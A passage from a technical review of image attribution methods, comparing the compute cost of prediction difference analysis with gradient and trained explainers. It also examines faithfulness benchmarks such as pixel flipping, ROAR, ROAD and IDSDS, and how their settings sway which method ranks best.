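In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues averaged 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG on a graphics processor (GPU). Gu and Tresp later timed PDA and contextual PDA, which classifies each patch by itself, on a Tesla K80, a GPU from 2014. They also ran AlexNet on an ordinary processor (CPU).

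| Network | PDA | Contextual PDA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, on the CPU | 380.82 min | 1.81 min | 210 |
| AlexNet | 20.71 min | 10.82 s | 115 |
| VGG16 | 86.62 min | 42.68 s | 122 |
| Inception v3 | 184.67 min | 93.34 s | 119 |
| ResNet | 97.21 min | 49.10 s | 119 |
| DenseNet | 61.25 min | 30.39 s | 121 |

Based on the number of passes, contextual PDA should be 250 times as fast as PDA, because it uses one pass instead of 10 samples and visits one position in 25. The measured speedup on the GPU was only about half that. For VGG16, the time per pass works out at about 11 milliseconds for PDA and 23 for contextual PDA.

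Smaller batches are a more likely cause of the gap than cutting out and resizing the patches. A GPU is efficient when it processes many images at once, and contextual PDA has far fewer images to process. This would also explain why the ratio was closer to 250 on the CPU, where batch size matters less. The patch work probably isn't the cause, because it takes the same time for every network and so would have lowered the ratio much more for AlexNet, which is fast, than for Inception.

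The old timings differ by a factor of two even on the same type of GPU. Zhou and Kainz measured 3.3 seconds for a batch of 160 images on VGG16 with a K80, and from this estimated that one PDA map needs 172 minutes of forward passes. That is about twice the total that Gu and Tresp measured. Zhou and Kainz counted 501,760 passes, with one position for every pixel, but this choice explains less than a tenth of the difference. The rest presumably comes from the software and batching.

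Current hardware is much faster. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) timed nine attribution methods on an RTX 4090, a recent consumer GPU. The table gives the average seconds per map for five of them. Ra-NEM is the paper's own method, which trains a second network to produce the maps.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
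| Grad-CAM++ | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.124 |
| RISE | 16.599 | 9.235 | 11.303 |
| Ra-NEM, after training | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

On VGG16, RISE, which covers random parts of the image, took about 2,800 times as long as gradient saliency. The study did not include PDA, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Ra-NEM took 0.002 seconds, including a forward pass through VGG16, so one pass takes at most 0.002 seconds. At that rate, PDA's 462,250 passes would take about 15 minutes, and contextual PDA's 1,849 passes about 4 seconds. So PDA is now practical for studying a few images, but still too slow to explain every prediction of a system in regular use.

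### Using fewer positions

Moving the patch by more than one pixel at a time saves a lot of computation. With a step (stride) of 5 pixels, PDA needs 18,490 passes, or about 37 seconds at the same rate, but the map becomes coarser and noisier. At stride 1, an interior pixel's score averages 100 patches with 10 samples each, or 1,000 altered images. At stride 5, it averages only 4 patches, or 40 altered images, so the finding that 10 samples per patch are enough may not hold at larger strides.

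Gu and Tresp tested the stride with contextual PDA. Large strides produced jagged maps, but the effect was negligible for strides from 1 to 5. Their method draws no random samples, so this test does not measure the extra noise in ordinary PDA.

Superpixels reduce the number of regions further. With 50 superpixels and 10 samples each, PDA needs 500 passes, which take about one second on the newer GPU. But every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, and the algorithm that draws the boundaries doesn't take into account what the classifier uses. Each superpixel also needs more samples for a stable score. Blücher and colleagues drew 600 for each one, which comes to about 30,000 passes per map.

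They also measured how quickly the scores settle on 50 handwritten digits, comparing maps made with different numbers of model calls to a reference map made with 1,200. PDA's maps closely matched the reference within 50 calls, while sampled Shapley values had not fully converged by 600. Each method had its own reference, so the test measures how stable the maps are, not whether they are correct.

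PDA can also score one region without scoring the rest. A doctor who wants to know whether a suspicious spot affected a prediction needs only the samples for that spot. But KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, has to fit the scores of all features together. Calculating exact Shapley values for 50 superpixels would require a prediction for each of the $2^{50}$ subsets, about a thousand trillion.

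The same flexibility makes it practical to test interactions between superpixels. Fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs, but only 49 include the superpixel with the highest score, so testing only those reduces the computation by a factor of 25.

Another option is a coarse-to-fine search, which scores large regions first and divides only the most important ones. For example, one could score 16 squares of 56 by 56 pixels, then split the best four into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 80 regions, or 800 passes at 10 samples per region. But if a large square contains strong evidence both for and against the class, the two may cancel, and the search would never divide that square.

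### Replacing ten samples with one average patch

Drawing fewer samples makes the scores noisier. Going from 10 samples to 1 cuts the number of passes tenfold but roughly triples the random error of each average. Zhou and Kainz avoid this noise by filling each patch once with its conditional mean, the average content for that patch under the Gaussian model. This also takes one pass per position, and in their benchmark it was about ten times as fast as the original PDA.

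The shortcut replaces an average of outputs with the output for an average input. Zhou and Kainz justify this in two steps. First, they replace the ordinary average of the probabilities with a normalised geometric mean. If replacement $s$ has probability $w_s$ and gives class $c$ a probability $p_c(s)$ and a logit $z_c(s)$, then

$$\frac{\prod_s p_c(s)^{w_s}}{\sum_j \prod_s p_j(s)^{w_s}} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_s w_s\, z(s)\Big)_c.$$

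The geometric mean is therefore the softmax of the average logits. The second step moves the averaging from the logits back through the layers to the image. This is exact for linear layers but approximate for a ReLU. If a ReLU's input is −1 for half of the replacements and +1 for the other half, its output averages 0.5, but its output for the average input is 0. The error is small when the input hardly varies or stays well away from zero.

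With two classes, the first step averages log-odds instead of probabilities. This raised the score in the earlier example with one extreme sample, but it can also lower the score. Suppose a network gives log-odds of 4 for the intact image, and log-odds of 4 and 0 for two equally likely replacements. The replacements' probabilities are 0.98 and 0.5, which average to 0.74, so PDA's score is 4.3 bits. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 and a score of 2.9 bits.

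Zhou and Kainz compared the approximation with an average over 500 samples, using AlexNet on 200 images. The error was very close to zero for more than half of the images. However, they tested one fixed patch location, which may often have contained unimportant background, where any two replacements give nearly the same prediction. The error could be larger for the patches that matter most.

Zhou and Kainz also tried a much faster version, which multiplies the gradient of the class probability by the difference between the original patch and its conditional mean. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, like gradient saliency. It found some of the important features, but they considered the maps too noisy to interpret.

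### Training a network to produce the map

Training a second network to predict maps can be worthwhile if someone needs thousands of them. CXPlain trains such a network for a given model. FastSHAP, ViT Shapley and Enouen and Liu's InstaSHAP are trained approaches to Shapley values. Most of the computation happens during training, and each new map then needs very little.

Ra-NEM is a recent example. Its mask network reads the classifier's internal features and scores every pixel. In each training step, the method keeps a randomly chosen number of the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the others with zeros, blur or noise. It then adjusts only the mask network, so that the classifier still gives a high probability to its original class.

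For VGG16, Møller and colleagues spent 980 seconds training the mask network on 10,000 images, which is about as long as the estimate for a single PDA map on the same GPU. Training the network saves time overall after about 60 maps compared with RISE, and after about 8,700 compared with integrated gradients.

Saving this computation makes the explanations less reliable. Gu and Tresp object that a trained explainer minimises its average error over a dataset, so it can be wrong about a particular image, which they consider unacceptable in fields such as medicine. Møller and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. After training, Ra-NEM predicts a map without testing it on the image, and it sometimes focuses on the wrong area. Its scores also only rank the pixels, so they don't show how much each one changed the prediction.

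A conditional expectation network allows the same removal experiment with less computation. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, train a copy of the original network on masked inputs, much as Frye and colleagues trained their imitating network. Marginalising a feature then takes one pass with that feature masked, without a set of samples or an imputer. For an image with 50 superpixels, a complete PDA map would take about 50 passes.

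A third of the training examples are intact, so that the copy learns to reproduce the original predictions. Another third are completely masked, and their target is the average prediction. In the remaining third, each feature has a 50% chance of being masked.

Richman and Wüthrich tested this on 678,007 French car insurance records with nine features. On unseen data with all features present, the copy's prediction error was almost identical to the original's (23.847 against 23.849). With all features masked, the copy's error matched that of always predicting the average. These checks don't cover inputs with only some features masked, which PDA and Shapley values depend on.

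The masking scheme would also need to change for PDA on images. Hiding each feature half the time suits Shapley values, which use feature sets of every size, but PDA hides only one feature at a time. With nine features, about 1.8% of the randomly masked examples have exactly one feature hidden. With 50 superpixels, such examples would practically never occur, so the network would have to extrapolate to the only kind of input that PDA uses. Hiding far fewer superpixels at a time during training should solve this.

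### The cost of the replacements

Pass counts don't include the time an imputer takes to produce replacements. A fixed colour takes almost no time. For PDA's Gaussian model, Zhou and Kainz measured about 5 minutes on a CPU for 501,760 samples. Those 5 minutes add 3% to their 172 minutes of forward passes for VGG16, but more than a quarter to the 18 minutes calculated from their batch times for AlexNet. They drew 100 values per patch, whereas a colour patch has 300, so a full implementation could take longer.

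A diffusion imputer can easily take longer than the classifier because it runs a large network many times for each fill. If each fill takes one second, the 462,250 fills for a PDA map take more than five days. With 50 superpixels and 10 samples each, the fills take a little over eight minutes, while the classifier needs about one second. These more realistic fills are therefore practical only with far fewer regions or samples.

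The fills don't depend on the classifier, so researchers who compare several networks on the same images can generate them once and reuse them. The average computation per map then falls with each additional network.

### Access to the network

Gradient methods need the network's internal calculations, or at least software that can differentiate through them. PDA needs only to submit altered images and read the resulting probabilities. Gu and Tresp give three reasons for preferring methods that need only this access: they work with any classifier, allow comparisons between different types of model, and can explain a combination of several models without knowledge of its parts.

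This matters most for commercial image recognition services, which usually return predictions but not gradients. Each pass is then a paid request. At $1 per 1,000 requests, a full PDA map would cost about $462, contextual PDA $1.85 and the 500-pass superpixel version $0.50. PDA also needs the probability of the chosen class for every request. If a service lists only its top five classes, that probability may be missing for exactly the altered images that lack an important patch.

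One could estimate a gradient from the outputs alone by changing each input value slightly and recording the effect. With 150,528 colour values, a single gradient map would take 150,529 passes, about a third as many as PDA. Gradient methods therefore need little computation only when backpropagation is available.

Some removal methods also need access to the classifier's internals. PDA needs the activations of hidden units to make maps for them, and it needs the classifier's logits to make maps of logits. Other methods use gradients to search for the best region to cover. Ra-NEM needs the classifier's internal features to produce a map and the classifier's gradients for training, so it would not work with a service that returns only predictions.

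## Which maps do best when the highlighted pixels are removed?

The most common test of an attribution map removes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the prediction falls. A steep fall suggests that the network depended on those features. In the most thorough comparison of both families, sampled Shapley values came first, and PDA finished just behind layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and ahead of plain and integrated gradients. Other versions of the test rank the methods differently, partly because they measure different things.

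### Removing features in order

The test, called pixel flipping, removes features one at a time in order of their scores and plots the class probability against the share removed. The features are often patches or superpixels rather than single pixels. In the version often called deletion, the most important features go first, so a good map makes the probability fall quickly and a smaller area under the curve is better. If the least important features go first, a good map keeps the probability high for longer, so a larger area is better.

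An insertion curve starts with all features removed and restores the most important ones first. If the imputer is the same, this produces the same images as removing the least important features first, but in reverse order, so the area under the curve is the same. In practice the imputers often differ. Møller and colleagues, for example, follow a common convention that uses zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

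For example, suppose a picture has five patches, A to E, and the network gives its class a probability of 0.9. A and B carry the same evidence, which adds 0.6 as long as either is visible. C adds 0.3, and D and E add nothing. Map 1 ranks the patches A, B, C, D, E, and map 2 ranks them A, C, B, D, E. The table shows the probability after each removal.

| Map and order | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
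|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, most important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Map 2, most important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Map 1, least important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Map 2, least important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 |

Each step covers a fifth of the horizontal axis, so with straight lines between the points, the first area is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.9 + 0.3) = 0.33.

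Map 1 is better when the most important patches are removed first, because both copies of the main evidence disappear early. Map 2 is better in the other order, because one copy and C remain until the last two steps. The redundancy between A and B causes this disagreement. If a network added up the contributions of its patches, the two areas would have the same total for every map, so a map that was better in one order would also be better in the other.

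Removing each patch alone, as PDA does, gives C a score of 0.3 and all the others 0. With ties broken at random, this map's area averages 0.49 when the most important patches are removed first, compared with 0.57 for a random order. So it does better than chance but much worse than map 1, even though each score is correct for removing that patch alone. Pixel flipping removes patches together, and PDA does not measure their combined effect.

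### Early comparisons of PDA with gradients

Zintgraf and colleagues compared PDA with gradient saliency only by eye, on their 34 randomly chosen photographs. Gu and Tresp added a numerical test with VGG16 and 1,000 validation images. For each map, they found the highest-scoring position, covered it with a 9-by-9-pixel patch of a constant mean colour, and calculated the patch's weight of evidence (the fall in the log-odds of the class).

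Contextual PDA, which classifies each patch by itself, had a higher average than PDA and LIME. It came close to one gradient-based method, which the paper calls "GradBP" without explaining the name. The test covers only 0.16% of the image, so it measures whether a map finds one influential spot but doesn't measure the rest of the ranking.

It is surprising that PDA lost here, because it measures almost exactly the effect of removing one small patch. Part of the reason may be that each pixel's PDA score is an average over up to 100 overlapping patches, so the highest score may not fall at the centre of the most influential one. Also, PDA's replacement samples blend with the surrounding pixels, while a uniform patch adds edges, which may do the most damage on the recognisable details that contextual PDA highlights.

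### Rankings that change with the settings

In the study that introduced the R-OMS score, Blücher and colleagues examined how much the result of pixel flipping depends on its settings. They combined five imputers, four numbers of superpixels (from 25 to 5,000) and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 removal strategies. With each strategy, they ranked gradient saliency, integrated gradients, gradient times input, LRP and two smoothed variants on 100 ImageNet photographs. They ordered superpixels by the average score of the pixels in each one.

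The 40 strategies produced 17 different rankings when the most important features were removed first and 23 when the least important were removed first. The table gives four results for three of the methods.

| Place | Training-image patches, most important first | Training-image patches, least important first | Diffusion model, most important first | Diffusion model, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
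| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient saliency | Gradient saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradient saliency |

Integrated gradients is first in two columns and last in the other two. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone could promote almost any method by choosing the settings under which it does best. This can happen without bad faith, because papers that propose a new method often use pixel flipping to show that it is superior, and most use only one setting for practical reasons. A win under a single imputer and order is therefore weak evidence, especially when the method's inventors chose both.

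How well the rankings agreed depended on the R-OMS score, which is the average probability during random removal and therefore also the area that a random map would get. The rankings agreed well at high scores when the most important features were removed first, and agreed best at medium scores when the least important were removed first. At low scores, the random map beat established methods in both orders, which Blücher and colleagues take as a sign that such settings are unreliable.

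Part of the reason is that the area from random removal limits how much a map can improve on it. If random removal gives an area of 0.1, a map can gain at most 0.1 when the most important features are removed first, by reducing the area to 0, and at most 0.9 when the least important are removed first. If random removal gives 0.8, the limits are 0.8 and 0.2. When there is little room for improvement, the methods finish close together and small side effects can change their ranking. The measurements fit this account. As the R-OMS score rose, the methods' curves moved further apart when the most important features were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together in the other order (−0.92).

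### Combining the two orders

Blücher and colleagues therefore add the gains from both orders. If $A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$ are the areas for the two orders and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the area for a random map, the symmetric relevance gain is

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{most}}) + (A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{random}}) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}.$$

The random area cancels out of the score. A random map scores 0 on average, and the theoretical maximum is 1 for any imputer. (One formula in the paper swaps which of the two areas should be large and which small, but the paper's diagram is correct.) In the five-patch example, maps 1 and 2 both score 0.36, so their opposite strengths count equally. The map made by removing each patch alone scores 0.12.

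Across the 40 strategies, the combined measure produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in how they ordered neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Its scores also varied less. For LRP, the standard deviation across strategies was about 0.02 for the combined measure, compared with 0.10 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.11 when the least important were removed first. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the agreed ranking is correct, since all 40 strategies could share a bias.

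The final comparison includes removal methods and divides the image into 25 superpixels. PredDiff here measures the effect of removing each superpixel alone, while ArchAttribute measures the effect of adding one superpixel to a completely covered image. The table gives the symmetric relevance gain, with classical inpainting as the test's imputer, and the gain from removing the most important superpixels first, with a diffusion model as the imputer.

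| Method | Symmetric relevance gain | Gain, most important first |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, mean-colour imputer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PredDiff | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Gradient saliency with SmoothGrad | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

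Blücher and colleagues conclude that removal-based maps are significantly more faithful than gradient-based and LRP maps. The table supports this for Shapley values but not for all removal methods, since LRP scored slightly higher than PredDiff in both columns. LRP also needs only one backward pass.

The test also favours Shapley values, because pixel flipping averages the prediction over every stage from an intact image to a fully covered one, and a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over the same range. PredDiff measures only the beginning of that range, and ArchAttribute only the end. So the result shows that Shapley values are the better guide to removing many regions together, but not that PDA gives wrong answers about removing one.

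The low score of integrated gradients should not count too heavily against the method either. Blücher and colleagues tested it only with an all-zero reference, and the test used 25 superpixels, so a map could not gain from fine detail. They suspect that averaging raw gradients within each superpixel is enough to give a clear signal.

### When the map and the test remove features in the same way

Removal-based maps have another advantage in pixel flipping, because the test can repeat the experiment that produced them. Suppose a picture shows a dog in front of a blank wall that doesn't affect the prediction. Covering part of the wall with a grey square lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.7, because the network reacts to the square's edges. An occlusion map therefore gives that part of the wall a score of 0.2. If the test also uses grey squares, the probability falls by the same amount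 and the map looks correct. A gradient map that correctly gave the wall no score would do worse.

Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage by calculating Shapley values with four imputers and testing the resulting maps with all four. Using the same imputer for the map and the test usually gave the best result, and where it did not, the difference was negligible. The table shows how far the symmetric relevance gain fell when the map used a different imputer from the test.

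| Imputer in the test | Smallest loss from a different imputer | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's average colour | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Training-image patches | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Colour taken from the image | −0.002 | 0.036 |
| Classical inpainting | 0.048 | 0.070 |

The largest loss with inpainting accounts for the gap between the two Shapley value rows in the previous table. Even with the worst imputer, Shapley values scored 0.40, more than LRP's 0.35, so matching the test's imputer cannot explain their lead over LRP. The comparison between PredDiff and LRP is less certain, because PredDiff scored 0.33 with the same imputer as the test. If it lost as much from a mismatch as Shapley values did, it would fall to about 0.26, close to plain gradient saliency.

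Testing a map with a different imputer from the one used to make it reduces the circularity but does not remove it. The two imputers can share a side effect, such as visible edges, and any removal-based map still measures the same general kind of change as the test. A gradient map measures the response to small changes, and it might do so perfectly but still score badly on this test.

### Retraining the network after removal

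A prediction may also fall because the altered images are unlike the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
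4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy is better for the map.

Average-coloured pixels were present throughout the new network's training, so they should not lower its accuracy by themselves. If its accuracy still falls, the removed pixels probably contained information that the remaining ones do not.

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining by removing 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random. The original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

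They also tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked reasonable. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

On three datasets of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than removing random pixels, at every level from 10% to 90% removed. SmoothGrad did no better. But two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. Squaring without averaging was only slightly better than random.

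Hooker and colleagues did not test PDA or occlusion. Testing PDA would have been computationally difficult because ROAR needs a map for every training image. At about 15 minutes per map, as estimated earlier for a recent GPU, PDA maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take that GPU more than 36 years. Even when maps are quick to compute, ROAR takes a lot of computation, because retraining five networks for each of 18 methods at each of five levels requires 450 training runs per dataset.

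*GANMEX* (2020) included occlusion in a retraining test. To explain why a network favours one class over another, it replaces features with content from an image of the other class generated by a neural network. The test trained a new classifier for each pair of classes it used. Occlusion with these replacements did best overall, ahead of expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many references. This shows that a removal method can do well after retraining. But the test came from the paper that proposed the replacements, and the result may be due more to them than to occlusion.

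The strongest objection to ROAR also concerns the retrained network, which need not use the same evidence as the original. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels, where the label always equals pixel 1 and pixel 2 is random. Suppose the network being explained uses only pixel 2. A faithful map highlights pixel 2, ROAR removes it, and the new network predicts the label from pixel 1 with perfect accuracy. The faithful map therefore gets the worst possible score, while a map that always highlights pixel 1, regardless of the network, gets the best.

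Real networks are not this bad, so the pixels they use overlap a good deal with the pixels that carry information about the class. But a map is most needed when the two differ, for example when a network relies on a misleading background. In such cases, ROAR can give a low score to a map that correctly shows which pixels the network uses.

### The shape of the removed area

Retraining can make a good map look useless, because the new network can learn from the outline of the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR removes pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The new network can then classify the image correctly from the position of the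 gap, so its accuracy stays high even though the object is gone.

They express this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself, and the last subtracts any information the mask would add to what the altered image already provides. If removed pixels have a recognisable colour, the altered image reveals the whole mask, so the last term is zero. In the left-or-right example, with both classes equally common, the mask alone supplies 1 bit, which is enough to identify the class.

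This may help explain why gradient maps did worse than random pixels in ROAR. Unlike a random mask, which contains no information about the class, a mask that traces the object may reveal its shape. Hooker and colleagues found that a simple edge detector, which ignores the network, did at least as well as the basic gradient methods, although its masks should reveal shapes too.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to see by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They report that rankings then agree much better between the two removal orders, and that retraining no longer changes the results significantly. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. It also avoids the two-pixel objection, because the test uses the original network.

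The shape of the mask still matters when the mask is hidden. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained the network.

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A map that highlights a rectangle looks far better on this test than one that highlights scattered pixels, even if neither uses any knowledge of the network. Removing the rectangle can erase an entire bird, while scattered pixels are easy to infer from their neighbours. Maps whose high scores form compact regions therefore have an advantage over speckled ones, whatever the network relies on. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants of SmoothGrad seemed to remove whole objects.

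To test this, Song and colleagues blurred maps before scoring them. They used nine kinds of map (including a few that ignore the network), three datasets and three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons in all. A slight Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Replacing each pixel's value with the highest in its neighbourhood improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. Maps that were smooth to begin with also did better. Within each dataset and level, a measure of the maps' smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

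Song and colleagues prove that blurring a map cannot add information about the network, so a better score after blurring doesn't by itself show that the map is more informative. Some gains may still be real, because averaging neighbouring scores can reduce noise, as PDA's overlapping patches do, and a less noisy map may rank regions more accurately. The random rectangle gives a clearer reason to distrust the scores, since it contains no information about the network that blurring could bring out.

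*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applies ROAR to small photographs. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, a removal method that searches for the most influential region of a given size. The paper suggests that these two methods did better because their maps are smooth, and its own maps did about as well once they were smoothed. Since smoothing can change which method scores best when results are close, Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness along with its ROAR score.

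### Removing one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both the unfamiliar images and the leak. They divide every image into 16 square patches and fine-tune the network on a training set in which half of the images have one randomly chosen patch set to zero. This makes the network familiar with images missing one patch, and the random position of the patch gives no information about the class.

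The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) compares two rankings of an image's 16 patches. The first ranks them by how far the logit of the correct class falls when each patch is removed alone, and the second by the sum of the map's scores within each patch. Spearman's rank correlation between the two is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The IDSDS is the average correlation over all test images.

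The fine-tuning changed ResNet-50 only a little, raising its accuracy on intact images from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the most damaging patch removed from every image, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, so about a third of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with missing patches. Unlike ROAR, this test needs only one fine-tuned network for all the maps, and training it took about seven hours. However, the test still examines the fine-tuned network rather than the original.

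Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods. The table gives some results for ResNet-50, along with two tests on the original network. Higher is better in every column, but values can be compared across columns only between the last two.

| Method | Patches removed in order | One patch removed, original network | One patch removed, fine-tuned network (IDSDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
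| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 |
| Integrated gradients, random-colour reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Gradient times input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The ranking changes most when one patch is removed instead of many. RISE, which covers many random parts of the image at once, is well ahead of integrated gradients when patches are removed cumulatively but behind it when only one is removed. The five-patch example shows how this can happen without any error. Map 1 had the smallest area when the most important patches were removed first. But its rank correlation with the effects of removing each patch alone is 0, because only C has any effect alone and map 1 ranks it in the middle.

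Whether to keep the signs in a map depends on the same choice. Taking absolute values improved integrated gradients' results when the test removed patches in order, one after another, but worsened them when it removed only one. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated the map after every removal, the signed versions did best in the cumulative test too. They suggest that the sign is informative about images close to the one being explained, while the magnitude is more useful once much of the image has been removed. A signed map may therefore score worse in ordinary pixel flipping partly because the test applies it to images very different from the one it describes.

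Several other details of the test had little effect on the ranking of methods. Filling the removed patches with noise or blur instead of zeros gave rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking, and using 4 or 64 patches instead of 16 gave 0.93 and 0.90. With 64 patches, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so the test could barely separate them. The test also cannot measure anything finer than a patch, which is a sixteenth of the image in the 16-patch version.

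IDSDS is circular for occlusion maps because its standard of correctness is itself occlusion with zeros, one patch at a time. An occlusion map calculated on the fine-tuned network with the same 16 patches would score exactly 1, even if the network's response to the gaps were misleading. Hesse and colleagues included neither such a map nor PDA. IDSDS is therefore better suited to comparing gradient methods with one another than to comparing them with occlusion.

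Gradients are a poor substitute for the removal experiment. The best gradient method reached only 0.255, while 17 forward passes would give the 16 effects exactly. The gradients may still be correct, since a slope doesn't have to predict the effect of removing a sixteenth of the image.

The prediction is much easier for some networks. BagNet-33 classifies small patches separately and averages the results, so its score for each patch is close to the effect of removing that patch. It scored 0.797, but its accuracy was 68.4%, below ResNet-50's 76.9%. Across the networks tested, higher accuracy generally went with lower scores. Hesse and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Another possible reason is that removing a patch affects a more accurate network less, which would make the 16 effects small and hard to rank.

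Maps of logits also scored higher than maps of probabilities for almost every method, but this is weak evidence for logit maps because the test measures changes in a logit.

### What the tests agree on

Some methods rank differently depending on the test. Gradient saliency did slightly better than integrated gradients on Blücher and colleagues' combined measure but clearly worse on IDSDS. Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients raised its score from 0.162 to 0.224 in Hesse and colleagues' cumulative test but lowered it from 0.196 to 0.049 in IDSDS. It also lowered the symmetric relevance gain from 0.23 to 0.12.

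The tests agree more about gradient times input, which came last or close to last in Blücher and colleagues' comparison and in all three tests by Hesse and colleagues. Grad-CAM did well in every test here that included it, although smoothness may explain some of this, at least after retraining. None of the tests shows that removal methods are generally better than gradient methods. Shapley values beat every gradient method that Blücher and colleagues tried, but they did not try Grad-CAM, and RISE did worse than Grad-CAM in all three of Hesse and colleagues' tests.

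### Training a network to score well

If the area under a curve measures faithfulness, an explainer can be trained to maximise it directly, as Møller and colleagues did with Ra-NEM. Calculating the full insertion curve would take one forward pass per pixel, so each training step uses random points on the curve instead. Their average is an unbiased estimate of the area.

Maximising the area doesn't always place the most influential features first. Suppose patch A alone gives a probability of 0.5, and B or C alone gives 0.2. B and C together give 0.9, while A with either of them gives 0.55. The best single patch, A, isn't in the best pair, so no ranking can have both at the top. Only the first two steps depend on the order. Starting with A gives 0.5 and then 0.55, while starting with B and C gives 0.2 and then 0.9. The second ranking has the larger area, although it places A last. Møller and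 colleagues prove that the ranking with the largest area has the best set of every size at its top if each of these sets includes the smaller ones, which isn't the case here.

The Ra-NEM paper reports that its maps are on average more faithful than those of other methods, as measured by these curves. This is good evidence that the training works, but much weaker evidence that the maps show which pixels the network uses, because the explainer learned to optimise the same quantity that the test measures. Both the training and the standard test also replace removed pixels with zeros and blur. An explainer could therefore learn which pixels produce the right output when everything around them is blurred, even if the network uses other pixels in the intact photograph.

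Møller and colleagues also report good results on measures that the training did not target, including how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. A pixel-flipping test with an imputer not used in training, such as a diffusion model, would show whether the explainer's advantage depends on the fills it was trained on.

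## What do tests that do not remove pixels show?

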